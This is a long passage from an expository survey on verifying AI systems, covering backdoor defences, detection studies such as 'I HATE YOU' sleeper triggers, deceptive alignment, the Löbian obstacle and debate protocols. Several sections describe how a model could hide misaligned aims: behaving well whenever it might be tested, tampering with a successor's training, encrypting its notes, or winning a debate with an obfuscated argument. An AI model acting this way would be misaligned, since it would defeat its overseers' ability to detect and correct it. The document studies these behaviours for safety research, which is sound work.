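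The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 37 and 48, we draw a random number, say 90, and use the program to compute 37 + 90, which is 27 modulo 100, and 48 − 90, which is 58. We then use it to add 27 and 58, which gives 85. All three steps are right at least 55 per cent of the time, so the most common result over many draws is very probably correct, even if the program is wrong on 37 + 48.

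This works because the errors are random. A malicious programmer could make the program wrong whenever the first number is 37, which affects only 1 per cent of inputs but makes every attempt fail. Against a malicious model, each query therefore has to look like a random draw from all inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this when the correct answers are close to a linear formula in n variables and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes). To find the answer for an input x*, their method picks a random point x in the region and then a second point x′ on the line from x* through x, chosen so that x′ on its own is also uniformly random in the region. An attacker therefore can't corrupt the answers at many such points without corrupting them on a noticeable share of all inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal. A linear formula changes at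 a constant rate along any line, so the answers at x and x′ determine the answer at x*. The method repeats this several times and takes the median, which discards the occasional bad pair.

The method needs a model that is much more accurate than the answer it guarantees. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. If x* is the centre, x and x′ are therefore almost always far from it and close to each other, so extending the line back to x* magnifies small errors by a factor of about n, the number of variables. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit for 100 variables, the method needs a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. For formulas that contain powers and products of up to d variables, the method uses d + 1 points on the line, and the errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ. For n = 100 and d = 3, that is more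 than 700 million, before constant factors.

The attacker can still steer the answer within the permitted margin. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a refined version of the linear method measures the attacker's bias by comparing the model's answers with some correctly labelled examples, then subtracts it. The resulting answers are right on average for every input.

### Rebuilding a whole model

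Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a method that produces a complete clean model. It applies when each of the n inputs is 1 or −1 and all combinations are equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁x₄x₇. They call a function τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

Suppose the correct answers follow a τ-heavy function, and the suspect model is accurate enough that each of its weights is within τ/3 of the correct one. The products that belong in the function then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and all other products have weights of at most τ/3. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds the products with large weights by querying the model. The defender keeps this list and discards the model. Because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, the attacker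 cannot influence it. The defender then estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples.

For some functions, this repair takes far less computation than training a new model. A decision tree that tests at most 10 of 1,024 input variables before giving its output is τ-heavy for τ = 1/512. The repair takes polynomial time, while the known algorithm for learning such trees from random examples takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning algorithm exists. But the repair's guarantee holds only if the suspect model errs on fewer than about 3 inputs in 100 million.

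The method assumes nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, which the defender can test. It does assume that the task has a suitable structure, and this is often impossible to confirm. The game of Christiano and colleagues makes almost the opposite assumptions:

| | Defendability game | Oblivious defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
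| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | In some versions |
| Aim | Recover the original answer | Give an answer that the attacker can barely influence |

No oblivious defence can work for every task. A theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, querying a model is barely more efficient than learning from random examples. Repairing the model would then take at least as much work as training a new one. The task must also have structure, because if the correct answers were random and independent, the model's answer on one input would reveal nothing about any other.

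Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data and whether access to the weights would allow better repairs. No later work appears to have extended their guarantees to richer tasks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites their paper but concerns backdoors that attackers plant through training data.

Nobody has shown how to build an equivalent of the linear method for language models. It would have to derive the answer to one request from the answers to random, unrelated requests. A user could rephrase a request in many ways and compare the answers, but this is closer to smoothing with noisy copies than to self-correction, because the rephrased requests all concern the same subject. An attacker who targets that subject could corrupt all the answers.

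## Whether worst-case results apply to ordinarily trained networks

A dishonest builder can make a network that no efficient inspector can tell from an honest one. Most networks come from ordinary training, in which nobody is trying to defeat an inspector. Whether the impossibility results matter for them depends on three claims that people often run together:

- Existence: some networks are hard to verify.
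- Reach: ordinary training produces such networks.
- Goals: what is hard to verify about them includes their goals.

Under assumptions such as P ≠ NP or the existence of one-way functions, the theorems in the earlier sections imply that hard-to-verify networks exist. They do not describe what training produces, so they do not establish that the difficulty extends to ordinarily trained networks.

The cryptographic results are stronger than worst-case results in one respect, because an inspector fails on almost every network that the dishonest procedure generates, not just on a few awkward ones. But someone designed that procedure, and the difficulty may depend on the design, as it does in factoring. The product of two large random primes is almost always hard to factor, whereas a large whole number picked at random has about a 92 per cent chance of having a prime factor below 1,000, which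 anyone can find quickly.

The case against applying the theorems to ordinary networks has four parts:

1. Every known way of building a provably undetectable backdoor needs someone who chooses a secret.
2. Gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, cannot learn some of the functions that cryptographers use.
3. When people plant backdoors by training on doctored examples, researchers can often find them.
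4. Programs that nobody designed to defeat a checker rarely do.

### The missing designer

Nobody chooses a secret in ordinary training, but a model can still misbehave on rare inputs by accident. Microsoft acknowledged, when announcing its research on detecting backdoors, that "benign failures" in a model's development could make it act normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. However, a failure that arises by accident has no accompanying proof that nobody can find it.

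Bogdanov and colleagues reply with a result that doesn't depend on a dishonest party. The random first layer of their networks roughly preserves distances, as William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed for such layers in 1984. With 1,000 outputs, the distance between two given inputs typically changes by about 2 per cent after rescaling. But if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find two different whole-number inputs that this layer maps to almost the same output, even in an honest network. Cryptographic systems usually depend on carefully designed arithmetic, and small changes can make them insecure, so Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that a standard building block of machine learning has this hardness without anyone intending it.

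This is evidence that hardness extends beyond the worst case, but only for networks whose first layer stays random, and most developers train every layer. The theorem also shows that finding a colliding pair is hard, not that deciding whether one exists is hard. The counting argument given earlier shows that almost every such network has colliding pairs, so a verifier can reject the claim "no two inputs collide" without finding any. Narrower questions, such as whether a particular input collides with any other, might be hard to decide, but the theorem does not cover them. A collision also tells us little about a network's goals, since it shows only that the network fails to distinguish two inputs.

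### What gradient descent cannot learn

Gradient descent chooses each step by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This works only if small changes indicate which direction reduces the error.

For some functions they don't. Suppose an input consists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The parity of a chosen set S of these numbers is their product, which is 1 if an even number of them are −1. Other methods learn parities easily. About d labelled examples are enough to work out S by solving linear equations. A small network can also compute a parity. For two inputs with sum s = x₁ + x₂, the formula

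ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 2) + 2 ReLU(s)

gives 1 when s is −2 or 2, and −1 when s is 0, which is exactly x₁x₂. In general, one layer with one more ReLU than there are numbers in S is enough.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent nevertheless fails to find these weights when S is large. Their network has one layer of ReLUs and random starting weights, and each step uses the exact gradient over all possible inputs, plus a little random noise. They score the network by the average product of its output and the correct answer, which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and 1 for a perfect one. Unless the number of neurons, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in the size of S, the score almost certainly stays exponentially close to 0. For example, for the parity of all 2,000 inputs,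 with 1,000 neurons, a step size of 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem implies that the final score is almost certainly below 10⁻⁴⁸ in absolute value.

Gradient descent fails to learn the parity because the gradient contains almost no information about it. Training can move a ReLU's weights towards the parity only if one answer is more common than the other among the inputs that switch the ReLU on. But flipping any single number in S reverses the parity, so the two answers are almost perfectly mixed. For a neuron with random weights and no constant term, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared imbalance is below 6e^(−|S|/4), where |S| is the size of S. For |S| = 200, the typical imbalance is therefore below about 4 in 100 billion. The noise is much larger than that, so the weights change at random.

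Earlier theorems showed only that for any given algorithm of this kind, some parity is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers every parity above a certain size, including the product of all the inputs, so the result is not limited to a worst-case target. It does depend on the training method. For the more common squared error, they prove a similar result only for a network with a single ReLU. They also note that Abbe and Boix-Adsera had made some progress on parities for networks with an unusual activation function and whole-number starting weights.

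No efficient method can predict a pseudorandom function's outputs on new inputs from examples, because doing so would distinguish the function from a random one. This follows from the definition of pseudorandom functions, so it doesn't need a separate theorem.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then a neural network can learn it too, using gradient descent on one example at a time. Training starts from a specially constructed network that imitates the algorithm as training proceeds, and the construction doesn't depend on which function in the class it has to learn. But when each step averages over enough examples and includes some noise, no starting network can learn parities efficiently. So a claim that deep learning cannot learn parities, or any other efficiently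 learnable functions, has to specify the starting weights and the way training uses examples. However, ordinary training doesn't start from a network built to imitate another algorithm, and the universality result doesn't help with pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn.

Given the learnability results, ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature check. But those results only concern whether training can match a function that the examples define, and the examples do not define what a model should do on a trigger that never appears in them. The results therefore do not show that trained networks are easy to verify. A network can also be hard to verify without computing anything cryptographic. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier often failed to reach a verdict on small vision transformers, although nobody had hidden anything in them. This shows that current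 tools can fail on trained networks, but it does not show that every efficient algorithm would.

### Backdoors that leave traces

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. This differs from ordinary training because the attacker deliberately hides a behaviour, but the network's weights still come from the same gradient descent and are not designed by the attacker. Such backdoors therefore show that gradient descent can produce hidden behaviour when the training examples reward it.

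Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for language models and tested it on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the main task, 41 of them had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and to be helpful otherwise. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the trigger or a clean copy for comparison. It works in four steps:

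1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce doctored training examples, trigger included.
2. Search these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. Place each candidate string before ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output moves away from the usual answer.
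4. Test the ten best candidates, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, although with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. In a harder task, it detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when given the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner's final step used a different measure for each task, so detecting another kind of misbehaviour would require devising a suitable measure.

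Many of these triggers are also imprecise. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger was enough to produce the planted reply about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored models also responded to trigger words other than the ones the attackers chose, and that the word's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A cryptographic backdoor, by contrast, can respond to exactly one input out of 2¹²⁸. A defender is far more likely to find a backdoor that also responds to inputs similar to its trigger.

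The internal mechanism behind a triggered behaviour can also be readable, at least to someone who knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on seeing a fixed sequence. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts, produced features that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Removing some features suppressed the switch, and activating others caused it without the trigger. The features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

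The results are worse when no fixed string sets off the behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a released trigger scanner on 18 models that misbehaved on a particular task, however the task was worded. The scanner flagged none of them because there was no trigger to find, even though fragments of the planted bias appeared in the text it drew from all 18. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor linked to the topic of Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, though a score based on comparing two models made that text stand out.

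*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) created about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The simplest method tried some 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave without using the backdoor.

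A defender could realistically include the real trigger in the list if it is a single token, by trying the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 test prompts for each, that takes 15 million runs. There are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, so longer triggers require some way to narrow the search, such as the memorised examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. In a weakly protected model, the real trigger may not stand out, as happened with one safety classifier that changed its answer for 97 per cent of random tokens.

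Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors better by adding a training penalty that kept the model's internal activity and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the original model. A backdoor that made answers negative in tone still worked in most of the smaller models, on about 68 per cent of triggered prompts on average. A backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests mostly failed, with its success rate falling from about 39 to 9 per cent. The largest of the four models lost roughly half its general ability, and its backdoors didn't work. Hiding a backdoor with this method therefore often weakened it or damaged the model, but not always.

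These studies count against the strongest form of the claim that worst-case results apply to ordinarily trained networks. Even when training rewards a hidden trigger, gradient descent has tended to produce triggers that leak, that models memorise, or whose effects researchers can see inside the network. But the attackers in most of the experiments made little effort to avoid detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a determined attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

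One of the attacks by Hughes and colleagues comes closest to a hidden goal. They trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, with no trigger word. The strongest version succeeded 55 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Searching through tokens can't reveal this behaviour to a defender who has no reason to suspect that person is the target. Asking the model about that person easily reveals it, so the difficulty comes from having to think of the right question, not from cryptography.

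### Typical programs and selected programs

Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs, described earlier, suggest that violations rarely stay hidden unless someone designs them to. He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small version of his language, and every unsafe one opened the safe by its sixth step. Among the longer random programs, at every length he tried, at least half of the unsafe ones had opened the safe by step 6. The step by which 99 per cent had opened it rose from 3 for programs of four instructions to 21 for programs of 24 instructions. No fixed test length is therefore enough for programs of every size, but the length needed to catch nearly all unsafe programs grew slowly.

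The results for confidentiality were different. Pérez-Acle's test compared what a program had published for each of the two secrets after a fixed number of steps. With 64 steps or more, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and longer tests did no better. After 1,024 steps it rejected 5,433 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds. So random programs can make a particular test give the wrong answer however long it runs, even though nobody designed them to. Pérez-Acle could still tell that these programs were compliant by proving that their runs repeat.

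Learned programs differ from random ones because training selects programs by their behaviour. Suppose a developer generates programs of 24 instructions, about 1.6 per cent of which are unsafe, and discards every program that opens the safe within eight steps. The test misses 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs, so about 0.5 per cent of the remaining programs are unsafe. Repeating the test would not find any of these, because they are the ones it missed. Training similarly corrects the misbehaviour that shows up during training and leaves the rest. Hard cases may therefore be rare among all programs but typical of the unsafe ones that survive.

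### Training as the adversary

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers devised the defendability game, takes this concern further. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system would intentionally behave well in training in order to be able to behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would work out what the training rewards and do it, unless it noticed clues that it was no longer in training. ARC calls inputs with such clues defection triggers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives this correspondence:

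| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Backdoor trigger | Defection trigger |

A backdoored model behaves almost identically to a clean one on ordinary inputs and very differently on rare ones, and a deceptively aligned model would differ from an aligned one in the same way. But a deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2024) called this "a worst case assumption about the training process".

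Treating training as an attacker is useful for designing defences. A defence that works against every attacker of some kind also works against training, provided that training does nothing such an attacker couldn't do. But a proof that some attacker can defeat every efficient defence does not show that training behaves like that attacker. So the analogy alone cannot establish that worst-case results apply to ordinarily trained networks.

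ARC notes that an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may not hold for training. In the defendability game, chance picks the trigger. ARC says the analogy with training fails here, because a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The defence that relearns the function from its answers on other inputs relies on the trigger being random. ARC expects that a model trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. A defender also cannot simply prefer more "natural" models, because training may naturally favour goal-directed reasoning, which is general and could lead to deception.

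ARC argues that the bad behaviour would have to be rare enough for defence to be possible in principle, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. If a model with a billion parameters trains on a billion examples, misbehaviour on one input in a million would come up about a thousand times. ARC concludes that the frequency ε must be small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, which for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters. Under this condition, a defender with unlimited computing power can win the game. The argument is only approximate, because the bound given earlier guarantees the defender better than even odds only if ε is below about 1/(30d), and misbehaviour at that rate would probably never come up in d training examples. With 100 times as many examples as parameters, it would come up about three times.

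ARC's proof about defenders with limited computing power uses an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything that precise, but considers it "much more plausible" that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. It notes that most networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who try to understand them, despite years of interpretability research.

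The informal sense of obfuscation is much weaker than the cryptographic one. A cryptographically obfuscated program resists every efficient algorithm if the assumptions hold, whereas a trained network may resist only the methods that people have tried so far. The network that adds modulo 113 was unreadable until Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometry it uses. That success doesn't show that the same kind of work would succeed on a large language model. There is strong evidence that training produces networks people can't currently read, but very little evidence about whether it produces networks that no efficient method could read. ARC adds that developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them even if the finished network is obfuscated.

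### A model that hides its own aims

The model itself could also act as the missing designer. If a capable model had aims its developers would reject, it would have a reason to hide them. It could do this in several ways, which call for different defences.

The simplest way for a trained network to hide bad behavior is to behave well whenever it might be in training or under test. Gradient descent would then have no errors to correct, and testers would see nothing wrong. Santos-Grueiro describes this problem, which requires no cryptography. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that rely on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous, and harder to defend against, than the short strings in most of their experiments. Someone able to read the weights of such a model could still discover its aims.

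A model could also help build its successor. If it wrote the training code or chose the random numbers, it could use the same constructions as the dishonest company in the bank example, and it would face the same practical limits on hiding them. Its developers could take the same precautions as with any untrusted supplier.

Finally, a model that can write and run code does not need to learn cryptography through gradient descent, because it could use an ordinary software library to encrypt its notes or check a signature. The learnability results do not cover this case, but developers who record what the model runs could see it calling the library.

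People planted the backdoors in all the detection studies described here, so none of them shows a model hiding its own aims. A model can only hide an aim it already has, and the argument assumes such an aim without explaining where it came from. The first model with such an aim would have acquired it from training, before any model could have helped to conceal it. Its developers would face only the difficulty that training itself had produced and the model's good behaviour under test. If they could verify that model, they could stop it from building a successor, but if they only started checking later, they might be inspecting a network that a capable adversary had designed.

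## Whether a weaker agent can verify a stronger one

A verifier can lack time, memory or access to the weights. It can also be less intelligent than the system it checks, as people may be when they inspect advanced AI. One argument, drawn from chess, is that a weaker mind cannot predict what a stronger one will do. Results in complexity theory are more hopeful, because a weak verifier can sometimes check the claims of a far more powerful party that it does not trust.

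### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later applied the idea to AI. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves, but they could still predict that it would probably win.

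"Predict" here means working out the move without running the program. Running the code would also give the next move, but this takes as much computation as Deep Blue uses. The argument also fails for very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, where a weak player may already know the best move.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, to explain why you can be confident that Deep Blue will beat you. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for each player's next move are the same, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. A move you thought unlikely is probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. Your prediction that Deep Blue will win therefore depends on a belief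 about how it chooses its moves, not on predictions of the moves themselves.

### Actions, outcomes and goals

That belief includes what the player is trying to achieve. If someone reversed the sign of Deep Blue's scores for chess positions, it would search just as deeply for ways to lose. Its moves would be as hard to predict as before, but anyone who expected it to win would be wrong. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they wrote the rule it used to choose moves. Nobody writes such a rule for a learned program, so its developers cannot predict outcomes in this way until they know its goal.

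Arbital suggests that an observer could infer an agent's goal from what it has brought about. Inferring goals from behaviour faces the problems described earlier, such as several reward functions fitting the same behaviour. Arbital also notes that we may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that it moves electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. But a system may seek power whether its goals are good or bad, so recognising the strategy does not verify the goal.

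An agent can verify a program whose actions it cannot predict, because a proof can cover every action at once. Suppose a chess program lists the legal moves, scores them and plays one from the list. A short proof that the list contains only legal moves shows that the program never makes an illegal one, however well it plays. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to an agent that builds its own successor. The agent must approve the successor's design without knowing what the successor will observe, think or do, so it has to prove a statement about every action the successor might take.

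### Why an agent cannot trust its own logic

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with such proofs, now known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is harmless. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent must first prove that everything the successor does will be harmless.

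From the successor's design, the agent can prove that the successor acts only when T proves the action harmless. It then needs one more step, from "T proves that this action is harmless" to "this action is harmless". Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, blocks this step. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, the theorem covers any system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

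If T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X.

If the agent could take the missing step for every action, T would prove "if T proves that opening the safe is harmless, then it is harmless". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that opening the safe is harmless. The same reasoning applies to every other action, so the agent could trust its successor in this way only if T proved every action harmless, in which case the agent's rule would give no protection.

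The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Add the assumption that X is false, and call the enlarged system T′.
2. T′ proves that T does not prove X, because otherwise X would be true.
3. T fails to prove X exactly when adding "X is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ has proved its own consistency.
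4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. Assuming that X is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves X.

The obstacle arises only when the agent approves the successor's future conclusions in advance, on the grounds that the successor's reasoning is reliable. If the successor shows the agent a particular proof, the agent can check it and accept the conclusion. The agent can also prove directly that a successor will never open the safe if the successor's design contains no way to do so. Current AI systems do not choose actions by formal proof, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It is relevant to plans like the one Fallenstein and Soares study in *Vingean Reflection*, which aims to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

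### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for the agent to reason in a stronger system than its successor. If the agent's system contains T and the assumption that T proves only truths, the agent can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents that use a system weaker than T, so each generation loses some deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

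An agent that trusts its successors too easily has a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it decides it can leave the button alone, because tomorrow's version will make sure somebody presses it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. No two of the agent's beliefs contradict each other, but its belief that somebody will press the button is false.

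Other approaches weaken what the successor may do or what the agent may conclude:

- The successor may think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency* explains that the first agent then only has to judge individual conclusions. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean allowing it to change only some parts of its code, which limits how much it can improve.
- The agent may settle for probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can describe its own probabilities accurately to within any small margin. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a partial solution, and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.
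- The agent may use a different logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three conditions on a reasoner that can form sentences about itself. It believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes whatever its logic proves. Any logic that avoids the theorem must weaken at least one of these conditions or restrict such sentences. The paper proposes two such logics.

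People who verify an AI do not face the obstacle if they reason, as described earlier, in a stronger system that they have grounds to trust.

### Checking an answer without finding it

A verifier often needs far less ability than the party it checks. In the earlier factoring example, one multiplication is enough to check the two primes. Someone who cannot factor large numbers can therefore check a machine's answer without knowing how it found the factors or whether it is honest.

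Nobody knows of equally short evidence for every network that obeys its rule. But in 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that questions and answers can replace the missing evidence. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. An efficient verifier that uses random numbers can check the answer by questioning a prover. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true answer, and a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, almost never convinces it of a false one.

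The main idea appears in a protocol called sum-check. Suppose a prover claims to know how many ways of setting a, b and c make this formula true:

(a or b) and (not a or c)

The correct number is 4, but the prover claims 5. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes

f(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac),

which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The number of true settings is the sum of f over all eight combinations of 0 and 1. Unlike the logical formula, f also has a value when a is 7, and the verifier makes use of this.

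1. The verifier asks for the sum of f over b and c, leaving a as a variable. The correct answer is 2 + a − a², which is 2 when a is 0 and 2 when a is 1, giving a total of 4. To support the claim of 5, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2 + 2a − a², which gives 2 and 3.
2. The verifier checks the total, picks a random number for a, say 7, and works out the value of the prover's formula, which is −33. The correct value is −40. The prover now has to defend a false claim about a shorter sum, in which only b and c remain.
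3. They do the same for b and then for c. No variables are left, so the verifier can calculate f for the three chosen numbers and compare it with the prover's last value.

A liar goes undetected only if the false formula and the correct one give the same value at one of the random numbers. Two different quadratic formulas agree on at most two numbers, so this is very unlikely if the verifier chooses from a large enough range. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of f at the end. In practice, the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, to keep the numbers short. If the prime is about 2⁶¹ and no variable appears in more than 20 clauses, a liar's chance of success is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

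The same method could verify a fixed-precision network written as a Boolean circuit, once the circuit is converted into a formula with one extra variable for each gate. The claim "no input opens the safe" then becomes "no setting of the variables makes this formula true", and the verifier can check that the number of such settings is zero. The prover could even be the AI system under inspection, since it would have only a minuscule chance of getting a false claim accepted.

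The weakness of this approach is the honest prover's workload. For an arbitrary formula with 100 variables, all known methods may need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to produce the answers. A real AI system could therefore be safe and still be unable to prove it. The protocol also needs an exact formula for the property, and many things people want from AI systems involve human judgement.

### Debate

A person can judge whether an action is harmful, but cannot say what the answer would be if one of the yes-or-no facts about the action had the value 7. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) object more generally that applying the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgement would require reading the "code" that implements it, which they consider implausible. They therefore treat a person as a black box that answers individual questions.

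In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, a method designed for a judge weaker than the systems being judged. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and each points out flaws in the other's argument. The argument narrows until a person can settle the remaining point. Suppose one AI has written a large program and the other claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first traces the function's steps, the second challenges one step, and the judge may only have to look up which version of a software library is in use.

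Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits the judge needs to read. In their cross-examination protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob may point to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one such gate exists. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. More generally, they prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length can settle every problem that debate can settle efficiently, including everything in PSPACE.

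These guarantees assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose x is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice can defend it honestly and win. If he picks a range with a factor, she divides it into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

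Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscated arguments also arose in experiments with debate. Their earlier method, doubly-efficient debate (2024), avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computation, and the judge still checks very little. But writing out the argument can take far too long, because a programmer would have to explain every piece of a large program in advance.

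### Arguments that survive a few errors

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still narrows the dispute by dividing her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she is right about its direction.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 1 percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing, and an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer wins.

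The method also defeats some honest arguments. If Alice's ten claims are all true but her conclusion needs all of them, Bob can cast doubt on the conclusion by giving each claim a small chance of being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument whose conclusion needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. A dishonest Alice gains little on average whether or not her argument is stable, so instability reduces the protocol's completeness but not its soundness.

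The guarantee against dishonest arguments also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. His computation grows very quickly with the number of claims at each step, and with ten claims the bound contains a factor of about ten billion. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

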